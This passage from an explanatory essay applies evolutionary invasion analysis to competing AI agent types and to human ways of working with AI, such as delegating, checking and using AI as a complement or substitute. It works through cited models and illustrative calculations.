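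The paper puts the probability that a single Qwen entrant takes over at 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, but Qwen would usually spread to about a tenth of the population and stay there for a while. The takeover probability alone doesn't distinguish this outcome from immediate failure. In a population of 300, Qwen would probably stay far longer, because it would have to lose about 32 agents by chance instead of three or four.

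### What makes rarity an advantage

A type benefits from being rare when its growth hurts its own members more than it hurts the rival. The simplest case is when the two types fill separate niches. Suppose a market has 600 coding jobs and 400 bookkeeping jobs a day, and each of its 100 agents can do only one kind. With 60 coding agents and 40 bookkeeping agents, every agent gets ten jobs a day. If there are instead 90 coding agents and ten bookkeeping agents, each bookkeeping agent gets 40 jobs and each coding agent gets fewer than seven on average, so people have a reason to switch back to bookkeeping agents.

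If all the agents compete for the same jobs, they lose this protection. Clark and colleagues explain that when a single resource limits every species, the one that can survive on the least of it outcompetes the rest. In a large class of models, the number of species that coexist at a steady balance can't exceed the number of separate factors limiting their growth.

These factors include enemies as well as resources. A predator or disease that mainly attacks the most common species gives rare ones an advantage. Hackers who write attacks for the most widely used AI agent could have the same effect.

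Agent types can also coexist because of crowding, where an action becomes less rewarding as more agents choose it. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for C agents, such as a set of charging slots. If at most C agents used it, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the agents that held back gained the point.

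Johnson's agents used very small language models (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) to predict the next round's demand from recent demand. Agents that Johnson calls followers tended to act on the prediction, and anti-followers tended to do the opposite. In the most elaborate version, agents adjusted these tendencies by trial and error and could also sense each other's groupings. Within about 50 rounds they typically split into three followers, three anti-followers and one in between, and the split was fairly stable.

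This mixture was useful only when the resource was not too scarce. When there was room for more than about 60% of the agents, diverse learning agents hardly ever overloaded it. When there was room for fewer than about half, they overloaded it more often than identical agents that tossed a coin weighted to match the capacity. With room for one agent out of seven, the most elaborate version overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for coin-tossing agents, as calculated from the rules. With 11 and 15 agents, the point at which the diverse agents began to do better than the coin-tossers was still near one half.

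Johnson also reports that some individuals profit from the chaos, since followers won 84% of their rounds when there was room for only one agent. But an agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away. Because 91.5% of rounds were overloaded, about nine-tenths of the followers' wins must have come from staying away, which earned them points but not the resource.

The experiment shows that opposite behaviours can persist together among agents that learn. It doesn't test invasion, because the same seven agents played throughout and none was copied or removed. If users had copied the winners when the resource was scarcest, followers would have spread and fewer agents would have crowded the resource, so selection might have reduced the overload.

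Johnson cites an experiment with commercial models to argue that the problem isn't limited to small ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put three or four agents in a similar game and told them the capacity. Larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents tossing coins would have overloaded it in 26% to 31%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the difference between large and small models may not be due to size, because other conditions also differed.

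Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. But they had given many of the agents personalities such as "risk-averse" or "contrarian", so some of this variety came from the prompts. Their result therefore isn't good evidence that a market would maintain three types.

Two types can also coexist when one free-rides on the other's generosity, if the generous type still gains enough from its own payments. Grok 4.20 and Qwen coexist this way at 50% risk. A lone Qwen agent among Grok agents earns 19.00, while Grok agents among themselves earn only 5.88 because they pay so much. Grok can also invade a large Qwen population because its extra payments usually rescue its group.

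The same averaging as before gives a balance at 95% Qwen and 5% Grok, where both types earn about 12.75. This is more than either type earns alone.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson explained coexistence by comparing how much two species differ in what limits them with how much they differ in overall competitive ability. The niche overlap, ρ, measures how strongly they hold each other back compared with how strongly they hold back their own kind. It is 0 if they don't compete at all, and 1 if a rival does as much harm as another member of the same species. The fitness ratio, κ, compares their competitive abilities. The two species coexist if

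ρ < κ < 1/ρ

*A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* uses this condition and the mutual invasibility test to predict whether two plant species can share a habitat.

The condition follows from the growth rate of a rare newcomer. If r is a type's profit without competition and a is the loss from each competitor, the growth rate of type B among established type A agents is

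r_B − a_BA r_A / a_AA

Here a_BA is the harm one A agent does to a B agent, and a_AA is the harm it does to another A agent. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives this expression from a standard model of competing species.

Suppose companies keep adding agents of a type for as long as they make a profit. An A agent would make $10 a day without competition. Each A agent lowers the daily profit of other A agents by 10 cents, so companies stop adding them at 100. Each A agent lowers the profit of B agents by only 5 cents. Likewise, each B agent lowers the profit of other B agents by 10 cents and of A agents by 5 cents. A B agent that would make $6 without competition makes 6 − 5 = $1 among 100 A agents, so it can enter. Because the effects are symmetric, ρ is 5/10 = 0.5 and κ is 6/10 = 0.6, which lies between ρ = 0.5 and 1/ρ = 2. If a B agent could make only $4 without competition,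 κ would be 0.4 and the agent would lose $1 a day among 100 A agents.

Now suppose B's developer copies A's features until each A agent reduces a B agent's earnings by 9 cents, and each B agent does the same to an A agent. The overlap rises to 0.9, and B survives only if it would make more than $9 without competition. Similar agents therefore have to be nearly equal in quality to coexist. If AI companies keep imitating each other's agents, a small advantage may be enough for one type to displace another.

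Either the fitness difference or the niche difference can determine whether two types coexist. In an experiment with a yeast and a bacterium, *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found that the fitness difference explained 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, while the niche difference explained only 9%. The experiment covered one pair of species, and nobody has made comparable measurements for AI agents.

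### Cycles among three types

With three types, the results of pairwise tests can form a loop in which type A beats type B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose two agents of the same type earn $10 each from a deal, while in a deal between different types the winner earns $12 and the loser earns $9. Each type then has an invasion fitness of +2 among the type it beats and −1 among the type that beats it.

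Every pairwise test predicts displacement, but all three types survive together. The population settles at one-third of each type, where every agent averages (10 + 12 + 9)/3 = $10.33. Deals between different types bring in $21 in total and deals within a type bring in $20, so a type that becomes too common makes fewer of the more valuable deals.

If the stronger side earns $11 and the weaker side $8, the invasion fitnesses are +1 and −2. The signs are the same as before, so every pairwise test gives the same result, but the mixture is now unstable. The market swings from nearly all B to nearly all A, then to nearly all C, then back to B, and each swing goes further than the last.

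The sizes of the invasion fitnesses determine whether the mixture is stable. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes the rule that the mixture is stable if the product of the growth rates around the loop is greater than the product of the rates of decline. In the stable example, the product of the growth rates is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the product of the rates of decline is 1, and these values are reversed in the unstable example.

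In a finite population, a large enough swing eliminates one type, and then one of the remaining two displaces the other. A larger population doesn't delay this much, because the time until a type disappears typically grows with the logarithm of the population. Going from a thousand users to a million only doubles it.

Strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can replace one another in a well-known loop, which *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* traces in a population of 100. A single tit-for-tat player, which copies its partner's last move, takes over a population of defectors with probability 1.3%, slightly above the 1% expected for a player with no advantage. Unconditional cooperators can then invade, because a mistake can start a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players but not between two cooperators. Once cooperators are common, defectors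 return. An analyst who tested only cooperators against defectors would predict that defectors take over, but would miss that tit-for-tat can then displace them.

### When a third type upsets a stable pair

A third type can also break up a pair that passed the mutual invasibility test. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each type's invasion fitness is the same against every other type. This is equivalent to each type earning a fixed amount from any other type and nothing from its own kind.

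Suppose types A and B each earn 1 from any other type, type C earns 0.4, and every type earns nothing from its own type. Every pair can then coexist. A and C balance at 71% A and 29% C. If B enters, it grows until A and B each have half of the market. They then average 0.5, because half of their partners are of the other type. C earns only 0.4, so it disappears, although it could coexist with A or B alone.

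The effect becomes stronger as the number of types grows, because each additional survivor raises the average that a weak type has to beat. Le and colleagues calculate that if N types have invasion fitnesses drawn at random between 0 and 1, about √(2N) of them survive. With 50 types, about ten survive, even though all 1,225 possible pairs would coexist. Real agents don't do equally well against every rival, so this number may not apply to them.

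Claude and Qwen are probably vulnerable in this way to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When Qwen is at its equilibrium share of 10.7%, a new Gemini agent has five Claude groupmates 57% of the time and earns 20.80 in those groups. To beat the residents' average of 18.70, it must average only about 16 in its other groups. In most of these, its groupmates are four Claude agents and one Qwen agent. If everyone contributes their usual amount, the pool reaches about 124 units and Gemini keeps 20. Once Gemini is established, neither Claude nor Qwen can grow when rare at this level of risk.

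No one has tested this, because the mixed games never included more than two models. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, and the experiment covered the 55 with one or two models.

### Invasion tests for many types

One way to extend the two-type test to more types is to remove each type in turn and check whether it can grow back among the rest. This correctly rejects the mixture of A, B and C with fitnesses of 1, 1 and 0.4, because C can't grow among A and B. But it assumes that the remaining types coexist, which is false in a three-type loop, where removing any type leaves a pair in which one displaces the other.

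Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, give a procedure that avoids this assumption:

1. List every smaller set of types that can persist without the others, including single types.
2. For each set, work out which of the missing types would grow when rare.
3. Draw an arrow from one set to another if every type the second set adds can grow in the first, and no type it drops can grow in the second.

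If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the signs of the invasion fitnesses are enough to determine whether all the types coexist. They do if every smaller set can be invaded by at least one type missing from it. If the arrows form a loop, the analyst also needs the sizes of the invasion fitnesses, as in the example with mixed deals. This result applies to the replicator equation, provided that no missing type exactly ties with the residents.

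If agents meet in pairs, a complete payoff table is enough to carry out these steps, but the work grows quickly with the number of types. Ten types have up to 1,022 smaller sets. Group games also require payoffs from groups with three or more types.

The available evidence on how often pairwise tests give the wrong answer comes from microbes. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, the pairwise results were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species outcomes, and yeast unexpectedly survived in all eight. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* also found a misleading case of pairwise exclusion. One strain of bacteria drove out another when nutrients were plentiful, but the two could coexist when both depended on a third microbe. Two AI agents that depend on the same scarce service might coexist for a similar reason, even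 if one would displace the other when that service was unlimited.

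## Human-run strategies facing AI agents

A person's way of working can also be a type, because people copy working habits from one another. One journalist writes every draft alone, another asks an AI for suggestions, and a third publishes what the AI wrote. Each of these habits can spread or disappear while the number of journalists stays the same. (Whether the human population itself survives is a separate question, which *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models.)

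AI can put pressure on a human-run strategy in three ways. People may change how much they delegate to AI, so that those who delegate more compete with those who delegate less. People may compete directly with autonomous agents for the same deals. Or people may interact with AI agents that behave as designed regardless of what they earn. These agents' share of the population stays fixed, but their presence changes which human strategies succeed.

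### AI as a complement or a substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies for creative work. Some people use no AI. Complement users ask AI for suggestions but produce most of the final work themselves. Substitute users give the AI minimal input and let it produce most of the work.

In each generation of the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person available. A learner typically falls short of that person's skill by an error α, but results vary. They follow a Gumbel distribution with spread d, which describes the best of several attempts and has a long upper tail. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up more skilled, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. People also follow a pairwise imitation rule, in which they compare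 their skill with that of a randomly chosen person and may copy that person's way of using AI.

The model assumes that AI reduces both the error and the spread, and that substitution reduces them more. The table uses the settings from the main comparison, with 1,000 people. The last two columns are new calculations from the model's formulas.

| Strategy | Error α | Spread d | Average skill, relative to the person copied | Skill gained per generation if everyone uses it |
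|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.711 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.526 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.356 | 1.37 |

Everyone in a mixed population copies the same best person, so the differences in average skill between strategies don't depend on how common each strategy is. Complement users outperform non-users by about 0.19, and substitute users outperform complement users by 0.17. Substitution can therefore invade both other strategies, and neither can invade it. Substitution is also the only evolutionarily stable strategy in Zhong and colleagues' simulations.

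Long-run progress depends on the best learner instead of the average one. Among N learners, the best can be expected to exceed the person copied by

−α + d(0.577 + ln N)

With 1,000 people, the bracket is about 7.5, so the spread matters far more than the error. Halving the spread loses 1.87 per generation, which is more than the 0.5 gained by halving the error.

Zhong and colleagues also simulated two separate populations, one starting with 10% complement users and the other with 10% substitute users. The substitute population had the higher median skill at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. Much of this delay probably occurred because the strategies took time to spread. If everyone had used the same strategy from the start, the formula would put the complement population ahead in the second generation.

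### When group boundaries protect complement users

Zhong and colleagues tested whether this long-run advantage could save complement use by dividing 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. People copied skills only within their group. When copying a way of using AI, they looked at someone from their own group with probability G, and otherwise at someone from the whole population.

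In a single run with G = 0.85, complement use spread through all three groups. With G = 0, substitution took over. In a sweep of 100 runs with other settings, complement use won only when G was above about 0.9. At that level, only about 7% of comparisons are with outsiders. That is a strict boundary for a company or profession whose members read the same websites as everyone else.

In the model, group boundaries protect complement users partly because no one can copy skills across them. If substitute users could copy the best work from a complement group, they would benefit from its variety without contributing to it, and they would have the same advantage as in a mixed population. People can usually see a rival's best novel or advertisement, so the model probably overstates this protection.

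The amount by which AI reduces variety matters too. Complement use beats substitution in the long run if

(extra loss of spread) / (extra cut in error) > α / (d(0.577 + ln N))

With the settings above, the left side is (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 1.5 and the right side is 0.27. Substitution would still be the slower strategy if it cut the spread by only 14% instead of 50%. The result for complement use is fragile, because a population of complement users would progress more slowly than one without AI if complement use cut the spread by more than 5.3% instead of the assumed 5%.

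Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning. If substitute users completed two rounds in the time others needed for one, they would gain 2.74 instead of 1.37, almost as much as complement users gain.

### Delegating and checking

People also choose how carefully to check what an AI produces. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies. Users can treat AI output as a prompt for their own reasoning, develop work with the AI over several rounds, audit each output before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept nearly everything. Hila models the choice between responsible use and full delegation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full delegation is defection.

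Hila expects one of three equilibria. In delegation lock-in, careful users give up checking because they can't match the output of those who don't check. In stratified assurance, a minority keeps checking, partly because of local norms. In high-integrity provenance, institutions require people to disclose their AI use and document their sources.

Hila's equation for lock-in gives the value of a way of working when n people use it:

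U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to produce them, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. Under delegation, quality eventually falls as n grows, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them.

Hila gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much depends on r. Let n be the share of people who delegate. Delegating takes one hour, and its quality falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as n rises from 0 to 1. Checking takes two hours, and its quality stays at 0.96. Checkers receive the benefit r in proportion to their share, 1 − n.

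| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A delegator among checkers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A checker among checkers | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| A delegator among delegators | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A checker among delegators | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With r = 0.2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Delegators can invade, and checkers can't return, however many people switch back. With r = 0.6, the game follows the threshold pattern, and delegation spreads only if its share exceeds 26%. A profession could then escape lock-in if enough members resumed checking together. Hila's argument uses both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the idea of a critical mass, but the two call for different remedies.

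*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds developers who respond to how much users check. Developers sell either safe or unsafe AI. Some users always adopt it without checking, others never adopt it, and the rest check and stop using AI that proves unsafe. Some of those who check do so less often after three safe rounds or three unsafe ones. A user's payoff rises by 4 with a safe product, falls by 0.8 with an unsafe one, and falls by ε with each check.

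While developers are safe, users who never check earn ε more per round than users who always check, so checking declines. A safe developer earns 3.5 from each user, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 from each user who never checks and 0.39 from each user who does. Unsafe development is therefore more profitable once more than 89% of users never check. At that threshold, the 11% who still check protect the other users, but only they lose ε per round by checking.

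The outcome then depends on how much checking lowers a user's payoff, ε. In simulations with equal starting shares, Bashir and colleagues found cycles at ε = 0.5 and collapse at ε = 1, where the population ends with unsafe developers and no users. The payoffs suggest that the difference depends on how soon checking becomes worthwhile. At ε = 0.5, users who check but cut back after repeated bad results begin to outperform users who never check when 51% of developers are unsafe, which is early enough for checking to recover. At ε = 1, this happens only when 80% are unsafe, and at 83% it becomes better to stop using AI altogether.

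When the cost of checking was low, users who check became common and developers stayed safe. But if checking has any cost, users who never check still do better when developers are safe, so a low cost slows the decline in checking without preventing it. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe, in which case no user needs to check. This result depends on the strong assumption that unsafe developers are fined even when none of their users check.

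In another version, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. When they tried a random strategy 10% of the time, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of ε = 2, but safe development collapsed at that cost when they experimented only 1% of the time. Random experimentation keeps some checkers that selection would otherwise have removed.

### What people choose when they can delegate

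Experiments suggest that people don't always copy the form of delegation with the highest payoff. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each played one game with an AI advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that could act alone. All three used the same model, and players could decline its help on any turn.

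Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the advisor for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only access to the delegate noticeably raised the group's gains, by 0.084 over a baseline of 0.537, where 1 is the best possible result. The evidence is weak because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for multiple tests, and the baseline came from an earlier experiment.

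Unassisted players also benefited from the delegate, gaining 21.6%. Because people can gain without delegating, delegation is less likely to spread through imitation. An analyst who used group gains as fitness would predict that the delegate spreads, while one who used stated preferences would predict that the advisor does.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results from collective-risk games. Groups reached their target more often when people chose or programmed an agent in advance to play for them, probably because they could no longer react emotionally during the game. But the gains were unequal, and most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. In other experiments, delegation increased dishonesty.

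### Competing under an AI label

When people compete directly with AI agents, the outcome depends on how others treat an agent as well as on its skill. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured the effect of the AI label alone. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points a round, and any two players could make a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision.

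In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned £0.725 a round and those with the human label earned £0.879. The gap was £0.223 when most of the group had the human label and £0.117 when most had the AI label, so it depends on how common each label is. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who delegate to an AI may also earn less.

An invasion test compares a lone player's earnings with those of groups whose members all have the other label. All-human groups averaged £0.805 per player, and all-AI groups averaged £0.768. If mixed groups earned about the same in total, a lone AI-labelled player earned roughly £0.65 and a lone human-labelled player roughly £0.88. The AI label therefore has an invasion fitness of about −£0.15, and the human label about +£0.11. To enter a human market, an autonomous agent would have to earn nearly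 a quarter more than a person labelled as AI.

This protection for human bargainers works only if people know they are dealing with an AI, and it may not extend to other situations. In the cooperation experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players saw only anonymous group results, and labeling a partner as human or AI made little difference. Under either label, people expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves in nearly half of cases.

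### Living among agents with fixed behaviour

AI agents that cooperate don't necessarily help human cooperators outperform human defectors. In the donation game, an agent that always cooperates gives the benefit b to both, so defectors keep their advantage of c, the cost of cooperating. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators can remove that advantage. If such agents make up a share f of a well-mixed population, human cooperators outperform human defectors when f is greater than c/b.

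Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, place agents at random in a network where each person has k neighbours. Agents that reward cooperators in this way favour cooperation when their share exceeds

((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

With c/b = 0.29 and four neighbours, 5% is enough, compared with 29% in a well-mixed population. The threshold is lower in a network because cooperators can form clusters. Even neutral agents, which give nothing to anyone, help if their share exceeds 17%, because they separate some cooperators from defectors.

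Adding agents increases cooperation among people only up to a point. In this example, Fu and colleagues' formula predicts that 42% of people cooperate in the long run without agents. This share peaks at about 78% when reciprocating agents fill 40% of the network, then falls because too many agents break up the clusters and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy. The formula assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy. Few communities would accept so many agents.

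*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a proposer offers either half or a tenth of a sum and the receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers can copy people or AI agents in their own role. When payoff only weakly influences whom people copy, a single AI receiver that refuses low offers makes both human groups fair, because people sometimes copy it by chance and it never copies them.

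When players strongly favor copying those with higher payoffs, AI proposers that always offer half don't help establish fairness, because they pay strict and lenient receivers equally, while lenient receivers also profit from low offers. Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict AI receivers are enough to establish fairness, as are about eight AI proposers that offer half only to strict receivers.

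Both numbers seem too low, given the payoffs. With 58 strict AI receivers and 100 lenient people, a low offer earns its proposer 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, while a fair offer earns 0.50. A fair proposer can't invade until there are more than 80 strict AI receivers, and strict human receivers can't invade until there are more than 25 discriminating AI proposers. At Song and colleagues' strongest selection, a lone fair proposer facing 58 strict AI receivers has a takeover probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁹. That is close to the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent, so the reported threshold may be a numerical artefact.

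People may also exploit generous agents. Han and colleagues describe a model in which an adapting population became less cooperative when its AI partners were cooperative enough. Agents that mimic other players may avoid this problem. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), Hintze and Adami found that such agents made cooperation easier to establish in a simulated public goods game.

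### When the strategy that dies out was worth keeping

A strategy can die out because it earns less than a rival in the same population. But whether people should regret its loss depends on how π(R,R), the payoff when everyone used the old strategy, compares with π(E,E), the payoff when everyone uses the new one.

In Zhong and colleagues' model, progress rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.76 per generation, when complement users displace people who work without AI, so protecting the old way of working would gain nothing. Progress falls to 1.37 when substitute users displace complement users. The entrant's advantage is about the same in both cases, 0.19 and 0.17, so it would be hard to tell from adoption figures alone which takeover is harmful.

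In the checking model, even developers lose if checking disappears and users then abandon unsafe AI. A user and a developer each earn 3.5 a round with safe AI and constant checking at ε = 0.5, but both earn nothing once users abandon the AI.

An analyst could tell the two cases apart before a takeover is complete by comparing a company or school that has already switched entirely with one that has not. The comparison has to last long enough for the drawbacks to appear. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, anyone who stopped before the eighteenth generation would have concluded that substitution was better for everyone.

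## Following a trait through many releases

The tests so far cover a fixed list of agents, but companies change their agents every few weeks. Adaptive dynamics is the part of invasion analysis that follows one trait through a long series of releases. The trait, such as how much effort an agent spends checking its work, can take any value in a range. Each release differs slightly from the last in that trait. A release that passes the invasion test takes over as the new resident, which the next release must then invade.

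### Two agents that share the work of checking

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from real agents. The example uses the mathematics of the continuous snowdrift game. *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) uses this game to explain how a uniform population can split into members that contribute a lot and members that contribute little. *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (Hauert, 2004) gives yeast as a natural case. Yeast cells release an enzyme that turns the surrounding sugar into food, and cells that produce little of the enzyme can eat the food too.

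Suppose two agents write code for the same project, and each can check it. The resident spends effort x on checking and the entrant spends y, both between 0 and 1. Both agents benefit from every error that either one finds, so the benefit depends on their total effort s:

B(s) = 6s − 1.4s²

Each agent pays only for its own checking:

C(y) = 4.56y + c·y²

Here c is negative, so each extra bit of checking takes less effort than the one before, as it might once an agent has set up its tests. The outcome depends on whether c is −1.6 or −1.

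Invasion fitness is again the entrant's payoff among residents minus the residents' own payoff:

f(y, x) = [B(x + y) − C(y)] − [B(2x) − C(x)]

The selection gradient, D(x), is the slope of this function where y equals x. It gives the direction and strength with which selection pushes the trait. The slope of the benefit at total effort 2x is 6 − 5.6x, and the slope of the cost at x is 4.56 + 2cx, so

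D(x) = 1.44 − (5.6 + 2c)x

With c = −1.6 and a resident effort of 0.2, the gradient is 0.96, which is positive, so selection favors slightly more checking. An entrant with effort 0.25 has an invasion fitness of +0.0485, and one with effort 0.15 has −0.0475.

For small steps, the gradient also gives the result of the reverse test. If moving from 0.2 to 0.25 is a gain, moving back is a loss of nearly the same size, so the entrant displaces the resident. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, cites a general proof that an entrant very close to the resident replaces it whenever it can invade. The exception is where the gradient is close to zero.

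### Where the trait stops

A singular point is a trait value at which the selection gradient D(x) is zero. Solving D(x) = 0 gives x* = 1.44/(5.6 + 2c), which is 0.6 for c = −1.6 and 0.4 for c = −1.

A singular point is convergence stable if small steps lead towards it from both sides. This requires the gradient to be positive below the point and negative above it, so D(x) must slope downwards there. The point is evolutionarily stable if no nearby entrant can invade a population that has reached it. This requires the invasion fitness to have a peak at the point. Because both functions in the example are quadratic, the invasion fitness has an exact short form:

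f(y, x) = D(x)(y − x) − (1.4 + c)(y − x)²

At the singular point the first term is zero, and the sign of 1.4 + c decides the rest.

| | c = −1.6 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gradient | 1.44 − 2.4x | 1.44 − 3.6x |
| Singular point | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Slope of the gradient | −2.4 (convergence stable) | −3.6 (convergence stable) |
| Entrant's fitness at the singular point | +0.2(y − 0.6)² | −0.4(y − 0.4)² |
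| Can nearby entrants invade? | Yes, on both sides | No |
| Result | Effort moves to 0.6, then splits | Effort settles at 0.4 |

With c = −1.6, the burden of each extra check falls faster than its benefit as an agent checks more. An agent at 0.6 has taken on the burdensome early checks but not the lighter later ones, so it can gain by checking either more or less.

A singular point can also repel the trait. If the benefit is 3.4s − 0.5s² and the cost is 4y − 1.5y², the gradient is x − 0.6, so the trait falls if it starts below 0.6 and rises if it starts above. A market that starts at 0.55 loses all its checking, while one that starts at 0.65 moves to full effort. A small difference in the first release therefore decides whether agents end up earning 2.30 each or nothing.

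Selection leads agents to put in less effort than would be best for everyone, because the effort of checking falls entirely on the agent that does it, while its partner benefits just as much. With c = −1.6, agents earn 3.02 each at the singular point, but they would earn 3.46 if they all raised their effort to 0.93. With c = −1, they earn 2.24 at the singular point, compared with 3.01 at an effort of 0.81.

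### How one type becomes two

When a trait reaches a convergence-stable point that isn't evolutionarily stable, the population can split into two types whose traits then diverge. Biologists call this evolutionary branching.

In the example with c = −1.6, agents with efforts of 0.55 and 0.65 can coexist in proportions that give both the same payoff. Against this mixture, a new entrant's payoff is a U-shaped function of its effort, so an entrant between the two earns less than they do, and one outside that range earns more. The same holds for every later pair, so successful releases become more extreme until one type checks as much as it can and the other doesn't check at all.

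At that stage, two full checkers earn 3.44 each. When a full checker is paired with a non-checker, the full checker earns 1.64 and the non-checker earns 4.60. Two non-checkers earn nothing. The invasion fitnesses are 1.64 for full checkers and 1.16 for non-checkers, so the two types balance at 59% full checkers. Both types then earn 2.69, which is less than the 3.02 that every agent earned before the split.

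An analyst would have trouble predicting the split. When all residents are at 0.6, an entrant at 0.65 has an invasion fitness of only 0.0005, about a hundredth of the invasion fitness for the same step from 0.2. If payoffs vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula n = 8σ²/s² from the section on payoff tables gives about 300 games per pairing to confirm the entrant's advantage at 0.2, and 2.9 million at 0.6.

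Testing distant entrants takes fewer games than testing near ones. In a market at 0.6, a non-checker has an invasion fitness of 0.072 and a full checker 0.032, which take about 140 and 700 games to confirm. With c = −1, both extremes would fail to invade a market at 0.4. This shortcut works here because quadratic curves bend by the same amount everywhere. With other curves, a distant entrant might succeed where all the near ones fail, or fail where they succeed.

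### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot shows the results of all such tests at once. The horizontal axis gives the resident's trait and the vertical axis gives the entrant's. Shading marks the combinations in which the entrant can invade. On the diagonal, the resident and entrant are identical, so the invasion fitness is zero.

In the checking example, a steep straight line crosses the diagonal at the singular point. The shaded areas lie above the diagonal to the left of this line and below the diagonal to its right. Residents with low effort therefore lose to entrants that check a little more, and those with high effort lose to entrants that check a little less. Effort thus moves toward the singular point, a property called convergence stability.

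To check evolutionary stability, one draws a vertical line through the singular point. With c = −1, the steep line leans left, from a resident effort of 0.45 at the bottom of the plot to about 0.33 at the top. The vertical line then runs only through unshaded areas, so the singular point is evolutionarily stable. With c = −1.6, the steep line leans right, from 0.55 to 0.63, and the vertical line runs through shaded areas both above and below the diagonal, so the point is not stable. Two types can coexist where shaded areas overlap when the plot is folded along the diagonal.

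*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) uses these plots to study players' sensitivity to payoffs, which is the selection strength β of the copying rules and which most analysts treat as fixed. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, the plot is shaded everywhere above the diagonal and nowhere below it, so there is no singular point and sensitivity keeps rising. Average payoffs fall as players get better at learning that defection gives a higher payoff.

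In their snowdrift game, sensitivity settles at 5.58, because a noisier learner has an advantage over a very sensitive one. The noisier learner sometimes abandons an outcome that favours its partner, the partner gives way, and the noisier learner ends up with the higher payoff. In their stag hunt, sensitivity reaches 3.01, and the population then splits into players who choose almost at random and players who nearly always pick the best reply. If users' sensitivity to an agent's performance changes in this way, a value of β measured this year may be wrong for next year's releases.

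The shape of the benefit also matters in groups. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, studied players who share a pool with their neighbours on a network. When the benefit rises in proportion to contributions, there is no singular point. In groups of five, contributions rise to the maximum if the ratio of benefit to cost is above about 3.6 and fall to zero if it is below. When the benefit levels off, contributions settle at an intermediate value, which is lower in larger groups. When the benefit arrives only after contributions pass a threshold, a repelling point can appear, and a population that starts below it stops contributing.

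### When a release is a large jump

Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, say that the small-step assumption applies only to gradual evolution within one species. For an invasive species from another ecosystem, they think it makes more sense to compare very different traits. Many AI releases are like the invasive species, because a developer can change an agent's checking effort from 0.2 to 0.9 in a day by rewriting its instructions.

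The exact formula for invasion fitness still works for large jumps, but predictions from the selection gradient can be wrong. When c = −1, small steps always end at 0.4. In a market at 0.35 the gradient is positive, so an agent that checks slightly more can invade. If a developer concludes that more checking helps and releases an agent at 0.9, the agent will fail because its invasion fitness is −0.022.

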